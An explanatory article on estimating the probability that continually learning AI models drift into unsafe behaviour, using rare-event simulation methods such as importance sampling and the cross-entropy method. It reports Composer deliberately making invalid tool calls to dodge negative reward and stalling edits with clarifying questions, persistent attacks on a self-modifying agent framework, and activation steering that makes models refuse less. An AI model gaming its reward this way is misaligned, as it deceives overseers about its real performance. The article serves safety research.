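# Estimating the probability of rare harmful drift in continually learning models by rare-event simulation

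## What is being estimated, and why ordinary sampling fails

Rare-event simulation is a group of statistical methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by counting how often an event occurs in ordinary simulations. The methods concentrate computation where the event is more likely, then correct the estimate to account for this. Physicists developed early versions in the 1940s and 1950s to estimate how many particles get through a radiation shield, and engineers have since used them to study structural failures and overloaded networks.

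A continually learning model is an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts), memory or instructions keep changing in response to what it encounters in use. Developers do much of their safety testing before release, but a month later the model will be somewhat different, usually in harmless ways. The question is how likely it is that some sequence of experiences makes the model unsafe, and whether rare-event simulation can estimate that probability when ordinary testing can't. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this from start to finish for a continually learning language model. The evidence comes from fixed language models, simpler learning systems, and experiments on how learning agents drift.

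### The state and the update rule

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give a formal description that serves well as a starting point. Their subject is agents, meaning language models that act through tools, and in particular agents that modify themselves. They write the agent's state as a list of four parts: the model's weights; the text it works from, such as its instructions, stored memories and user profiles; its tools and skills; and the architecture that connects the pieces. An update rule takes the current state, the interactions of the latest step and the feedback on them, and returns the next state:

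Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Eₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, and Eₜ consists of the interactions, the feedback and any random numbers the update uses. The random sequence E₀, E₁, E₂, … is called the experience stream. A run is one simulated history of the model, from its starting state through a whole experience stream.

An optimiser, the procedure that turns feedback into weight changes, commonly keeps running averages of its past adjustments. For models that change their weights, the state should include these averages too, because two models with identical weights but different averages will change differently after the same experience.

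If the state includes everything that carries over from one step to the next, the process is a Markov process, meaning that two runs that reach the same state face the same probabilities from then on, however they got there. This is partly true by definition, since whatever carries over counts as part of the state. The state therefore includes a queue of conversations waiting for the next round of training, a code base that the model edited yesterday and will open again tomorrow, and, strictly, a user who has learned to distrust the model's answers. The last of these is hard to write down, but leaving it out matters in practice because some of the methods stop a run halfway and continue several copies of it, and a copy that lacks part of the state faces different probabilities from the original.

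The distribution of the experiences Eₜ also depends on the model's state Sₜ. For example, a model that asks more questions gets more answers to learn from, and a model that avoids a kind of task gets no feedback on it. Memory can strengthen this feedback. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the model itself chooses when to add, update, delete and retrieve memories. A mistaken entry can then influence the choice of the next one, so errors accumulate, whereas an error in an ordinary document search affects only one lookup. Lin and colleagues point out that parts of the update rule f may also be inside the state, as when an agent rewrites the code that governs its own updates. The same description still applies if the changeable part of the rule counts as state and f is the fixed program that runs it.

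Drift does not require the weights to change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with frozen weights that distil a short lesson from each task into an external memory M. Given a new task x, the agent retrieves the relevant lessons M(x), so its output depends on the pair [x; M(x)]. In the paper's experiments, lessons from harmless tasks alone were enough to make agents less safe. The paper also distinguishes an offline setting, in which the memory is frozen once the agent is at work, from an online setting, in which the memory keeps growing. The agent can drift during use only in the online setting.

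Now the event. Pick a test of safe behaviour, and let the unsafe set B contain every state that fails it. Start the model in a state S₀ outside B. Harmful drift within T steps means that the experiences carry the state into B at some step up to T, and the quantity to estimate is

p = P(Sₜ lies in B for some t ≤ T, given S₀).

Unsafe behavior that was present from the start but shows only later doesn't count as drift, although a weak test could make it look like drift. The value of p depends on the test, the horizon T and the distribution of experiences, so a model has no single probability of harmful drift. Of these three, the distribution of experiences is the most open to doubt.

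### Drift and harmful outputs

The probability p is easily confused with q(s), the chance that a model in state s produces a harmful output when answering requests from a specified source. The model stays fixed while q(s) is measured. Estimating q(s) when it is tiny is called low-probability estimation, and most existing work on rare events in language models addresses this problem.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. One model never changes and gives a harmful answer to one request in two million. Another starts out harmless, but in one run in a million it drifts and then gives harmful answers to half of all requests. Averaged over a very large number of deployments, after any drift has happened, both models have the same rate of harmful answers. In a single deployment, the fixed model's harmful answers are rare and scattered, whereas the learning model will almost certainly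 give none, unless it drifts and half its answers become harmful. Measuring q(S₀) before release would fully describe the fixed model. For the learning model, the result would correctly be about zero, but it wouldn't measure the risk of drift.

The two quantities are linked by the definition of B. A natural test is to count a state as unsafe if q(s) exceeds some limit, say 1%. Every simulated run must then end with a measurement of q(s), made on a frozen copy of the model so that it doesn't learn from the test. This is practical at a limit of 1%, but at a limit of one in a million, deciding whether a single run ended in B is itself a rare-event problem. This is a good reason to define harmful drift by a large, easily detected change in behaviour wherever such a definition covers the harm of concern.

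### Systems that learn in use

The clearest public case of weights that change with use is Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Composer is updated by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, dates the post to March 2026. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The company then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, users of the updated model kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The pace may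 be different now, because Cursor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted behaviors that Composer learned. At first they discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, the rate of editing would have collapsed.

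Both are real instances of a model's outputs shaping the data that next changes its weights. Neither is harmful drift in any serious sense, and neither happened by chance, since the reward pushed the model straight towards both. They also show that f includes the test suites that can block a release and the engineers who step in, as well as the training algorithm. An estimate of p that leaves out the tests and engineers would apply only if nobody were watching.

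Memory is the more common channel and has far more users. ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user since April 2024, at first mostly in response to a strong cue such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past conversations and writes the memory itself. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a new version of this process now handles memory for a service with hundreds of millions of users and histories several years long. Bonifacic (2026) covered the launch on 4 June in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Users can read and correct a summary of the memory. Lin and colleagues still list ChatGPT as a static agent, which fits the early product better than the current one.

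Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers something similar to companies that build agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that learn from every session and keep what they learn in files, which developers can export and manage. In May 2026, Anthropic added its own form of dreaming as a research preview. A scheduled process reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and revises the memories. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that the developer decides whether the revisions take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. The process also pools lessons across agents, so a bad lesson can spread beyond the agent that learned it. Memory was still the channel under discussion that November in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which treats learning from experience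 as a problem of deciding what to keep before knowing what will matter.

Outside companies have also taken up the idea. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) presents one software firm's method as a pattern that anyone can use. For tools and skills, the examples in Lin and colleagues' survey are research systems and open-source frameworks, including Voyager, an agent that writes small programs for itself and reuses them. Lin and colleagues also tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework built around self-modification, and the effects of all 40 persisted. This suggests that bad material tends to stay once it enters the state, but because the attacks were deliberate, the result doesn't show how often ordinary experience would do damage.

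The channels differ in how many runs are going on at once. Composer, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, has one set of weights for all users, so the deployment is a single run and any drift reaches everyone together. ChatGPT keeps separate memories for each user, so each user is a separate run. If each of 300 million users had a one in ten million chance of a memory that makes the model unsafe towards them, about 30 would end up with one. A probability that seems negligible for one history matters at that scale, which is the main reason to estimate probabilities this small.

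### The error of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which simulates n independent runs and reports the share that end in harmful drift. It requires no knowledge of how drift happens, works for any update rule that a computer can execute, and gives exactly the right answer on average. But when p is small, the error is large relative to p unless n is very large.

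Score each run 1 if harmful drift happens and 0 if not. A score of this kind has mean p and variance p(1−p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). What matters for a small probability is how large this is compared with p itself, since an error of 0.001 is fine when p is 0.3 and ruinous when p is 0.000001. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

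relative error = √((1−p)/(np)).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.1, for a relative error of 10%, gives n = 100(1−p)/p, which is very nearly 100/p for small p. The simulation therefore has to produce about 100 harmful runs to reach this accuracy. That takes around 10,000 runs in total if p is 1%, and 100 million if p is one in a million.

For many safety decisions, it would be enough to know p to within a factor of two or so. But even a relative error of 100%, which is barely better than a guess, takes about 1/p runs. With far fewer runs, usually none are harmful. Seeing no harmful runs in n still rules out, with 95% confidence, any p above roughly 3/n. A million runs without harm therefore show that p is probably below three in a million, but they can't distinguish one in a million from one in a trillion.

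### A toy learner

It helps to have an example small enough to solve exactly, so that there is a right answer to hold each method against. Let the whole state of the learner be one number, θ, which starts at 0. At each step the learner receives an experience x, a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and updates by the rule

new θ = 0.9θ + 0.1x.

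At each step, the new θ is nine tenths of the old θ plus one tenth of the latest input. A run lasts 100 steps and counts as harmful if the final θ is above 1.2.

An experience that arrived k steps before the last one has faded by a factor of 0.9ᵏ, and so contributes 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × x to the final θ. The draws are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the final θ is

0.01 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹⁹) ≈ 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.0526.

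The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.229. The harm threshold of 1.2 is 5.23 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it with probability p ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one run in 12 million. By the formula above, plain Monte Carlo needs about 1.2 billion runs for a relative error of 10%.

Simulating 1.2 billion runs is feasible for this learner, since each run is a hundred multiplications and additions, but not for a language model. If one run, including its hundred updates and the final safety test, took an hour on one processor, all of them would take about 137,000 processor-years.

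The toy model has some realistic features. A single experience is unlikely to cause the harm, because a jump from 0 past 1.2 in one step would require x to exceed 12. In a typical harmful run, the experiences tend to push in the same direction for a couple of dozen steps. The last one averages about 2.3 and the one ten steps earlier about 0.8, so most of them would look ordinary if examined one at a time.

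The toy is also unrealistic because the learner's state has no influence on the data it receives next, we know the distribution of x perfectly, and θ itself shows how close the run is to harm. The toy checks θ only at the end, whereas the general definition counts entry into the unsafe set at any step. Checking at every step would raise the probability by a factor of at most 100, because θ is no more likely to be above 1.2 at any earlier step than at the last.

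### Two ways round the problem

Importance sampling changes what the simulation draws. Write P(run) for the probability of a run under the true distribution, and Q(run) for its probability under a proposal distribution chosen to make harm common. Then

p = average over runs drawn from Q of [ 1 if harmful, otherwise 0 ] × P(run)/Q(run).

The ratio P(run)/Q(run) is the importance weight. A harmful run that is a million times likelier under Q than under P counts as one millionth of a run. With these weights, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the probability of harm under P, for any Q that gives some chance to every harmful run that P allows. How much the estimate varies around that value depends on the choice of Q.

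Splitting leaves the true distribution alone and divides the journey into stages. Choose a series of milestones A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ, each of which a run can reach only by way of the one before, with harm itself as the last. Then

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₘ given Aₘ₋₁).

For the toy learner, seven factors of a little under one tenth multiply to 8.4 × 10⁻⁸. Measuring a probability of one tenth to within 10% takes only about 900 runs. The simulation copies the runs that reach a milestone and drops the others, so each stage starts with plenty of runs. Placing the milestones requires a progress score, a number computed during the run that shows how close it is to harm. In the toy learner, θ can serve as this score, but it is far from obvious what could for a language model.

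## Importance sampling of experiences and the cross-entropy method

To apply importance sampling to a continually learning model, one runs the real update rule on altered experiences. For example, simulated users might praise a bad habit more often than real users do, so that drift becomes common enough to observe. Importance weights then correct the probability estimate for the alteration.

The main attraction is how little anyone needs to know about the model. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its experiences, each given the model's state at the time. The update rule doesn't appear in this product, because the next state follows automatically from the current state and the experience. The importance weight of a run is therefore

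w = P(E₀ given S₀)/Q(E₀ given S₀) × P(E₁ given S₁)/Q(E₁ given S₁) × …

with one ratio for each step. Anything random that the simulation leaves alone contributes a ratio of 1. The model can stay a black box, along with its optimiser, its memory system and the test suites that might block an update. The simulation only has to run it and keep track of how much likelier it made each experience. Every harmful run is also a complete history that could really happen, so engineers can read it and see how the drift came about.

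With a good proposal, reaching a relative error of 10% on the toy learner takes about 600 runs instead of 1.2 billion.

### The variance and the ideal proposal

Each run drawn from the proposal Q scores w if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The average score is p. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus p², and the square of a harmful run's score is w × w. One of these two factors converts an average under Q into an average under the true distribution P. The average square is therefore p × w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of the harmful runs that P itself would produce. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives, for n runs,

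relative error = √((w̄/p − 1)/n).

In plain Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so w̄ = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A better proposal lowers w̄ by sampling the harmful runs that are most likely more often than they actually occur. Because w̄ averages over every kind of harmful run, a proposal that makes most kinds more common can still do badly if it makes one kind rarer.

The smallest possible value of w̄ is p, and then the error is zero. This happens when every harmful run has a weight of exactly p, which means that

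Q*(run) = P(run)/p if the run is harmful, and 0 otherwise.

This ideal proposal is the true distribution conditioned on harm. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that a single run drawn from it would give the exact answer, but that its formula contains the probability we want to estimate.

Building the ideal proposal one experience at a time runs into the same problem. Let h(s) be the probability that a model now in state s will end in harm in the steps that remain. The ideal proposal multiplies the true probability of each experience by h(next state)/h(current state), so the more an experience raises the risk, the more its probability increases. Over a whole harmful run, the product of these ratios reduces to 1/p, because the intermediate terms cancel, the final h is 1, and h(S₀) is p.

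Still, a rough guess at h is useful. A poor guess only makes the estimate noisier, as long as it doesn't rule out any harmful run.

### Tilting the toy learner's experiences

Exponential tilting is the classic way to alter a distribution. It multiplies the probability density of each value x by e^(λx), then rescales so that the total probability is 1. This makes larger values more likely, and λ controls how much more. Tilting a standard normal distribution by λ only moves its mean from 0 to λ, and a draw x then has the weight e^(−λx + λ²/2).

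The toy learner meets 100 experiences, and each could have its own λ. For normally distributed inputs, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard method of moving the mean to the point with the highest probability density among those that produce the event. For the toy learner, this point is the most likely sequence of experiences that brings θ to 1.2.

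Write aₖ for 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ, the effect on the final θ of each unit of x received k steps before the last one. The probability density of a sequence depends only on the sum of the squares of its experiences, and falls as that sum grows. So the task is to find the smallest sum of squares for which the contributions add up to 1.2. The solution makes each experience proportional to its own effect, xₖ = c × aₖ. Substituting this into the condition gives

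c × (a₀² + a₁² + … + a₉₉²) = 1.2.

The sum in brackets is the variance of the final θ, 0.0526, so c = 22.8. The last experience should have a mean of 22.8 × 0.1 = 2.28, and each earlier experience should have 0.9 times the mean of the one after it. Fifty steps before the end, the mean is about 0.01.

With these means, the final θ has an average of 1.2 and its old standard deviation of 0.229, so half of all runs end in harm. Multiplying the 100 weights together gives a simple result, because the λs are proportional to the aₖs:

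w = e^(13.68 − 22.8θ).

The weight depends only on where the run ends. A run that just reaches 1.2 has a weight of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and a run that ends higher has a smaller weight, so no single harmful run can dominate the estimate.

It remains to find w̄. Let z = 5.23 be the threshold in standard deviations, and let N(y) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds y, so that p = N(z). Averaging the weight over the true harmful runs, and completing the square in the exponent, gives

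p × w̄ = e^(z²) × N(2z) ≈ 4.96 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Dividing by p² gives w̄/p ≈ 6.95, so the relative error is √(5.95/n). It reaches 10% at n = 595, about two million times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo needs.

The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. If we raised the threshold until harm had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the same method would need about 920 runs, and plain Monte Carlo would need 10¹⁷.

But the toy learner is an easy case because it can go wrong in only one direction. Suppose a final θ below −1.2 also counted as harm. The true probability would double, but the proposal would almost never produce a run that ended there, so the estimate would nearly always be about half the true value. Very rarely, such a run would appear with a weight above 10¹⁷ and make the estimate far too high. Bai and colleagues address this by searching for every such point of highest density and mixing proposals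 centred on each of them. Their search requires the event to have a known geometric form, and nobody knows one for a language model's drift.

### The cross-entropy method

We found the right means for the toy learner with algebra. For a model that we can only run, we have to estimate them by simulation, and the standard way to do this is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. The method starts from a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as the mean of each experience, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal Q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called cross-entropy in this literature, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions.

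We can't write down Q* without knowing p, but p is only a constant factor in this calculation, so it doesn't affect which parameters are best. We can therefore fit the parameters using only examples of harmful runs. For normal distributions with adjustable means, the best mean for each experience is its weighted average over the harmful runs.

At the start there are no harmful runs to average, so the method begins with an easier event and works up. It needs a progress score for each run, and goes as follows:

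1. Simulate a batch of runs, using the true distribution the first time.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the best tenth of the runs reached, or at the real threshold if that is lower.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs above the temporary threshold, counting each by its importance weight.
4. If the temporary threshold is still short of the real one, simulate a new batch from the new proposal and repeat.
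5. Once the fit has used the real threshold, draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and estimate p from it.

The weights in step 3 make the fit favour the harmful runs that are most likely in reality. De Boer and colleagues explain that without these weights, nearly the same loop becomes an optimisation method that searches for the highest-scoring run, however improbable it is.

With large batches, the toy learner's temporary thresholds would be about 0.29, 0.70 and 1.05, and the fourth round would reach 1.2. The final means would be about 3% higher than the ones above, because harmful runs overshoot the threshold a little, but the error would be practically the same. The batches must be large because there are 100 separate means to fit. A proposal with two parameters, the last mean and the rate at which earlier means shrink, could be fitted with much smaller batches.

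De Boer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small network of five links with random lengths. They estimated the probability that the shortest route across it is longer than 2, which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Five rounds of 1,000 samples produced a proposal, and a final 100,000 samples gave a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples and roughly 2,000 times as much computing time to match that error. The fitted proposal also showed which links mattered, raising the average length of one from 0.25 to 1.69 and of another only from 0.1 to 0.13.

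The method has few settings. Kroese, in *Cross-Entropy Method*, suggests keeping the best 1% to 10% of each batch. Minimising cross-entropy differs slightly from minimising variance, but Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein report that the parameters the two criteria give tend to coincide as the event gets rarer.

Researchers are still extending the method. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) adapts it to problems with many random inputs, and *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies the extra error from fitting the proposal to samples. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (2025) applies it to paths that move randomly in continuous time. In that setting, the ideal proposal is a control, a push that depends on the path's current position. A learning model's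 state also follows a random path, so this version is closer to the drift problem than a five-link network is.

### Proposals that respond to the state

The means for the toy learner were fixed in advance. In a more complicated system, which experience is dangerous depends on what has already happened, so the proposal for the next experience should depend on the current state. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train such proposals, but they all tested fixed controllers, such as a driving program, rather than systems that were still learning.

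In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network that reads the state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. They used a version of the cross-entropy method that refits the network by gradient descent on the weighted high-scoring runs. They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. In one version, the pendulum fell in about 25 of every million runs. With 50,000 simulated runs, plain Monte Carlo was off by 99% on average, and a cross-entropy proposal that ignored the state was off by about half. A mixture of four proposals that used the state was off by 11%.

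A pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. In a version with continuously varying forces, a single proposal tended to cover only one direction, and its estimates were about half the true value. Using two proposals cut the average error to 10%. A continually learning model could presumably go wrong in many more than two ways, and nobody would have a list of them. Corso and colleagues also found in early trials that their methods failed when each disturbance consisted of many numbers, and a conversation with a user is far larger than any disturbance they tried.

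The method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) learns the function h directly. After every step it updates its estimate of the risk in the current state and adjusts the proposal to match, without waiting for the run to end. In a simulated left turn across traffic, where a crash has a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 1,000 runs were enough to train a proposal under which 75% of runs crashed. The probability estimates were much less precise, though, averaging about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ over five repetitions with a standard deviation just as large. The average is the right order of magnitude, and plain Monte Carlo would probably have produced no crashes, but this is far from 10% error. In the same tests, a cross-entropy proposal produced many crashes yet gave a probability estimate near zero, probably because it had concentrated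 on a few kinds of crash.

A proposal can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate if it rarely samples the most likely ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give the example of an automatic braking system that crashes only if its camera software misses the car ahead many times in a row. Making the software miss half the time at every distance caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs and gave an estimated crash probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. A cross-entropy proposal left the software almost as reliable as usual while the cars were far apart and made it miss more only as they came close. It caused fewer crashes and gave an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The standard error was three quarters of that estimate, and there was no known true value to compare it with.

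Reinforcement learning can also supply the importance weights. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) studies queueing networks that run indefinitely, and reweights individual states instead of whole histories. The ratio between the true and altered long-run distributions has no known formula, so the method learns it from simulated data. Its errors were smaller than those of the traditional approach. The method is better suited to estimating how often a system is in a bad state over the long run than to estimating the probability of reaching one within T steps.

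### A learner whose early luck matters most

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a random reward, without knowing at first which option has the highest average reward. Each time it chooses an inferior option, its regret grows by the difference between the best option's average reward and that option's. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms designed to keep expected regret as low as possible, so that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials T. Their analysis is exact enough to show how the learning system itself fails.

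Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as 1/x, for values of x up to a fixed fraction of T. The power of x is right, but the constant in front of it may not be. So roughly one in a million histories of a million trials each will waste a large share of its trials on an inferior option. The result covers normally distributed rewards and many other continuous ones. For yes-or-no rewards the probability falls somewhat faster, but still only as a power of x.

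Their proof applies importance sampling analytically, without simulation. They start with two options, A and B, where A is better, and tilt the rewards from A until it is worse than B. The algorithm works as designed under the tilted rewards, so it tries A a few times and then plays B almost always. Under the original rewards, the same history would be a serious failure, because B is the worse option. The probability of this failure is therefore about equal to the typical importance weight of such a history.

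Let d(A′, B) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the tilted rewards of A to the rewards of B, and d(A′, A) the divergence from the tilted rewards to the true rewards of A. In the altered world the algorithm tries A about log T/d(A′, B) times, and each try multiplies the weight by about e^(−d(A′, A)). The total is

w ≈ T^(−d(A′, A)/d(A′, B)).

For normal rewards with equal variances, each divergence is proportional to the squared difference between the means. Suppose A's true mean is 0.5 above B's. Tilting A's mean to 2 below B's gives an exponent of (2.5/2)² ≈ 1.56, and tilting it to 20 below gives (20.5/20)² ≈ 1.05. The exponent approaches 1 as the tilt gets more extreme, so the probability is at least about 1/T. It can't be much larger, because the expected regret would grow faster than the logarithm of T.

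The most likely cause of the disaster is unusually low rewards in the first few trials of the best option. The algorithm then stops choosing that option, so it never collects the rewards that would correct its estimate. Overrating B is a far less likely cause, because the algorithm would keep choosing B, and B's rewards would have to stay unusually high over a large share of all the trials. Fan and Glynn show that in histories with large regret, the inferior options give about their usual rewards.

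In the toy learner, the latest experiences matter most, because the effects of old ones fade and the learner's state doesn't influence which experiences come next. The bandit algorithm chooses its own data, so the effect of an early accident can become permanent. A proposal that altered only the last couple of dozen experiences would capture nearly all the harm in the toy learner and almost none in the bandit, and one that altered only the first few would do the reverse. To choose which of a real model's experiences to tilt, we would have to know whether the effects of its mistakes fade or become permanent.

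Real systems probably do some of both. When Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, it also avoided the feedback that might have taught it to edit well, as the bandit algorithm does when it abandons an option. A stored memory that affects which memories come next could make an early mistake persist, whereas ordinary weight updates may gradually overwrite one. A sensible precaution would be to use a mixture of proposals, some altering early experiences and others late ones.

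In the bandit problem, the proposal alters only the rewards from A, and the algorithm soon stops collecting them, so the importance weight has only about log T factors that differ from 1. A proposal that alters only a few decisive experiences should have much less variable weights than one that alters them all. It is hard to know whether importance weights stay usable over the long histories of a language model.

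The probability of failure is also very sensitive to the learning rule. Fan and Glynn show that trying the apparently worse options 1 + b times as often makes the probability fall at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). By this rough measure, 30% more exploration over a million trials makes failure about 60 times rarer. An estimate of p for one version of an update rule may therefore be of little use for the next version.

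### Learning from weaker agents

The cross-entropy method needs a score that shows which runs came close to failing. If a test reports only "failed" or "didn't fail", a batch without failures gives the method no information for improving its proposal distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem with two reinforcement-learning agents, one driving a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and the other keeping a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts after fewer than 300,000 attempts' worth of training, so collecting enough falls to fit a proposal distribution would have taken longer than training the agent.

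But earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the team had the records. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then used the network to estimate the final agent's probability of failure without any new runs.

They first used the predictor to find failures. They drew 1,000 random tracks for the driving task, or 10,000 random poses for the humanoid task, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the median agent, this took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The saving in time was smaller, because training the predictor took over an hour for the humanoid, but the search was still about 60 times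 faster overall.

Estimating the probability of failure is harder, since it requires sampling every important kind of failure in the right proportion. The ideal proposal is also slightly different, because Uesato and colleagues could choose the starting conditions but not the random events that followed. If f(x) is the probability of failure from starting condition x, the variance is lowest when the proposal samples x in proportion to its true probability times √f(x). Using f(x) instead of √f(x) would sample too rarely from the many starting conditions that look safe but occasionally lead to failure.

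On the driving task, this proposal needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. On the humanoid task, the proposal needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000, a 34-fold saving. This evidence is solid because the team measured the true probabilities separately with millions of ordinary runs. The 3,100-fold saving applies only to finding an example of a failure, so the smaller savings are the relevant ones for estimating a probability.

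The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The predictor can misjudge the strong agent's overall failure rate, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged, but it must get the relative risks of different situations about right. If training has removed the common failures and left an unrelated one, the tests will concentrate on the wrong situations and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the number of tests, but these would still miss failures too rare for random testing to find.

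The idea could carry over to a continually learning model. Versions with less safety training, or with larger updates after each experience, would presumably drift more often, and a predictor trained on their histories could show which experiences to make more common. Nobody seems to have tried this. Uesato and colleagues also had a much easier prediction to make, since twelve numbers described a whole track. The assumption that weaker and stronger models fail in related ways is also more doubtful for drift. A model with little safety training might become harmful after a few users encourage it, while a well-trained one might do so only after a long, odd sequence of experiences, and the weaker model would already have become harmful before reaching the end of it. More recently, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to language models that don't learn in use. In *Rare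 Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, they build the proposal by perturbing the model's own weights, and they tested it on events as rare as one in a billion.

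## Importance sampling of a language model's outputs

Several groups have applied importance sampling to language models whose weights don't change between samples. The prompt is fixed too, so the only randomness is in the text the model writes. These methods therefore estimate q(s) for a single prompt, not the probability of harmful drift, but they show how importance sampling performs with a large neural network and very rare events.

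A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. A proposal q assigns different probabilities, so the importance weight of a reply y is

w(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ given y₁)/q(y₂ given y₁) × …

This product has the same form as the weight of a run, with tokens in place of experiences. The model gives every p in it exactly, but nobody has a formula for the probabilities of what users will do next. A separate line of work, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces to Wu and Hilton, draws the prompt at random instead of the reply.

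### An unsafe version of the model as proposal

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first sampled many replies to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used no tricks to get round the models' safety training, and another model judged the replies. They tested five small open models, all far less capable than the best current ones: Phi-4, Olmo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Llama, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

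To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe version of the same model, which served as the proposal. They altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token, so that it refused less often. One setting controls the strength of the alteration. A strong alteration produces many harmful replies, but not the ones the original model would be most likely to give, so the weights become very uneven.

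Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original. The first mixes the two models at every token, giving each candidate token the probability

(1 − α) × (unsafe model's probability) + α × (original model's probability).

No token can then contribute a ratio above 1/α to the weight, and the proposal can produce every reply that the original can. The limit is a weak safeguard for long replies because it applies to each token separately. With α = 0.5, the ratios of twenty tokens could still multiply to about a million. The other setting is a switching point, after which the original model writes the rest of the reply. Every later token contributes a ratio of exactly 1, so only the tokens before the switch affect the weight. This presumably works because a model's first few words tend to determine whether it refuses.

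Angell and colleagues chose all three settings with a cross-entropy objective. They generated replies under randomly chosen settings, kept the harmful ones, and looked for the combination of settings that made those replies most likely, counting each reply in proportion to its importance weight. Evaluating a new combination only requires computing the probabilities of the existing replies. The search needs no intermediate thresholds because the altered models already produce enough harmful replies. A tenth of the requests were enough to choose one proposal, which they then used for all of them.

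With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates agreed with the 10,000-sample reference for most requests. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain Monte Carlo samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

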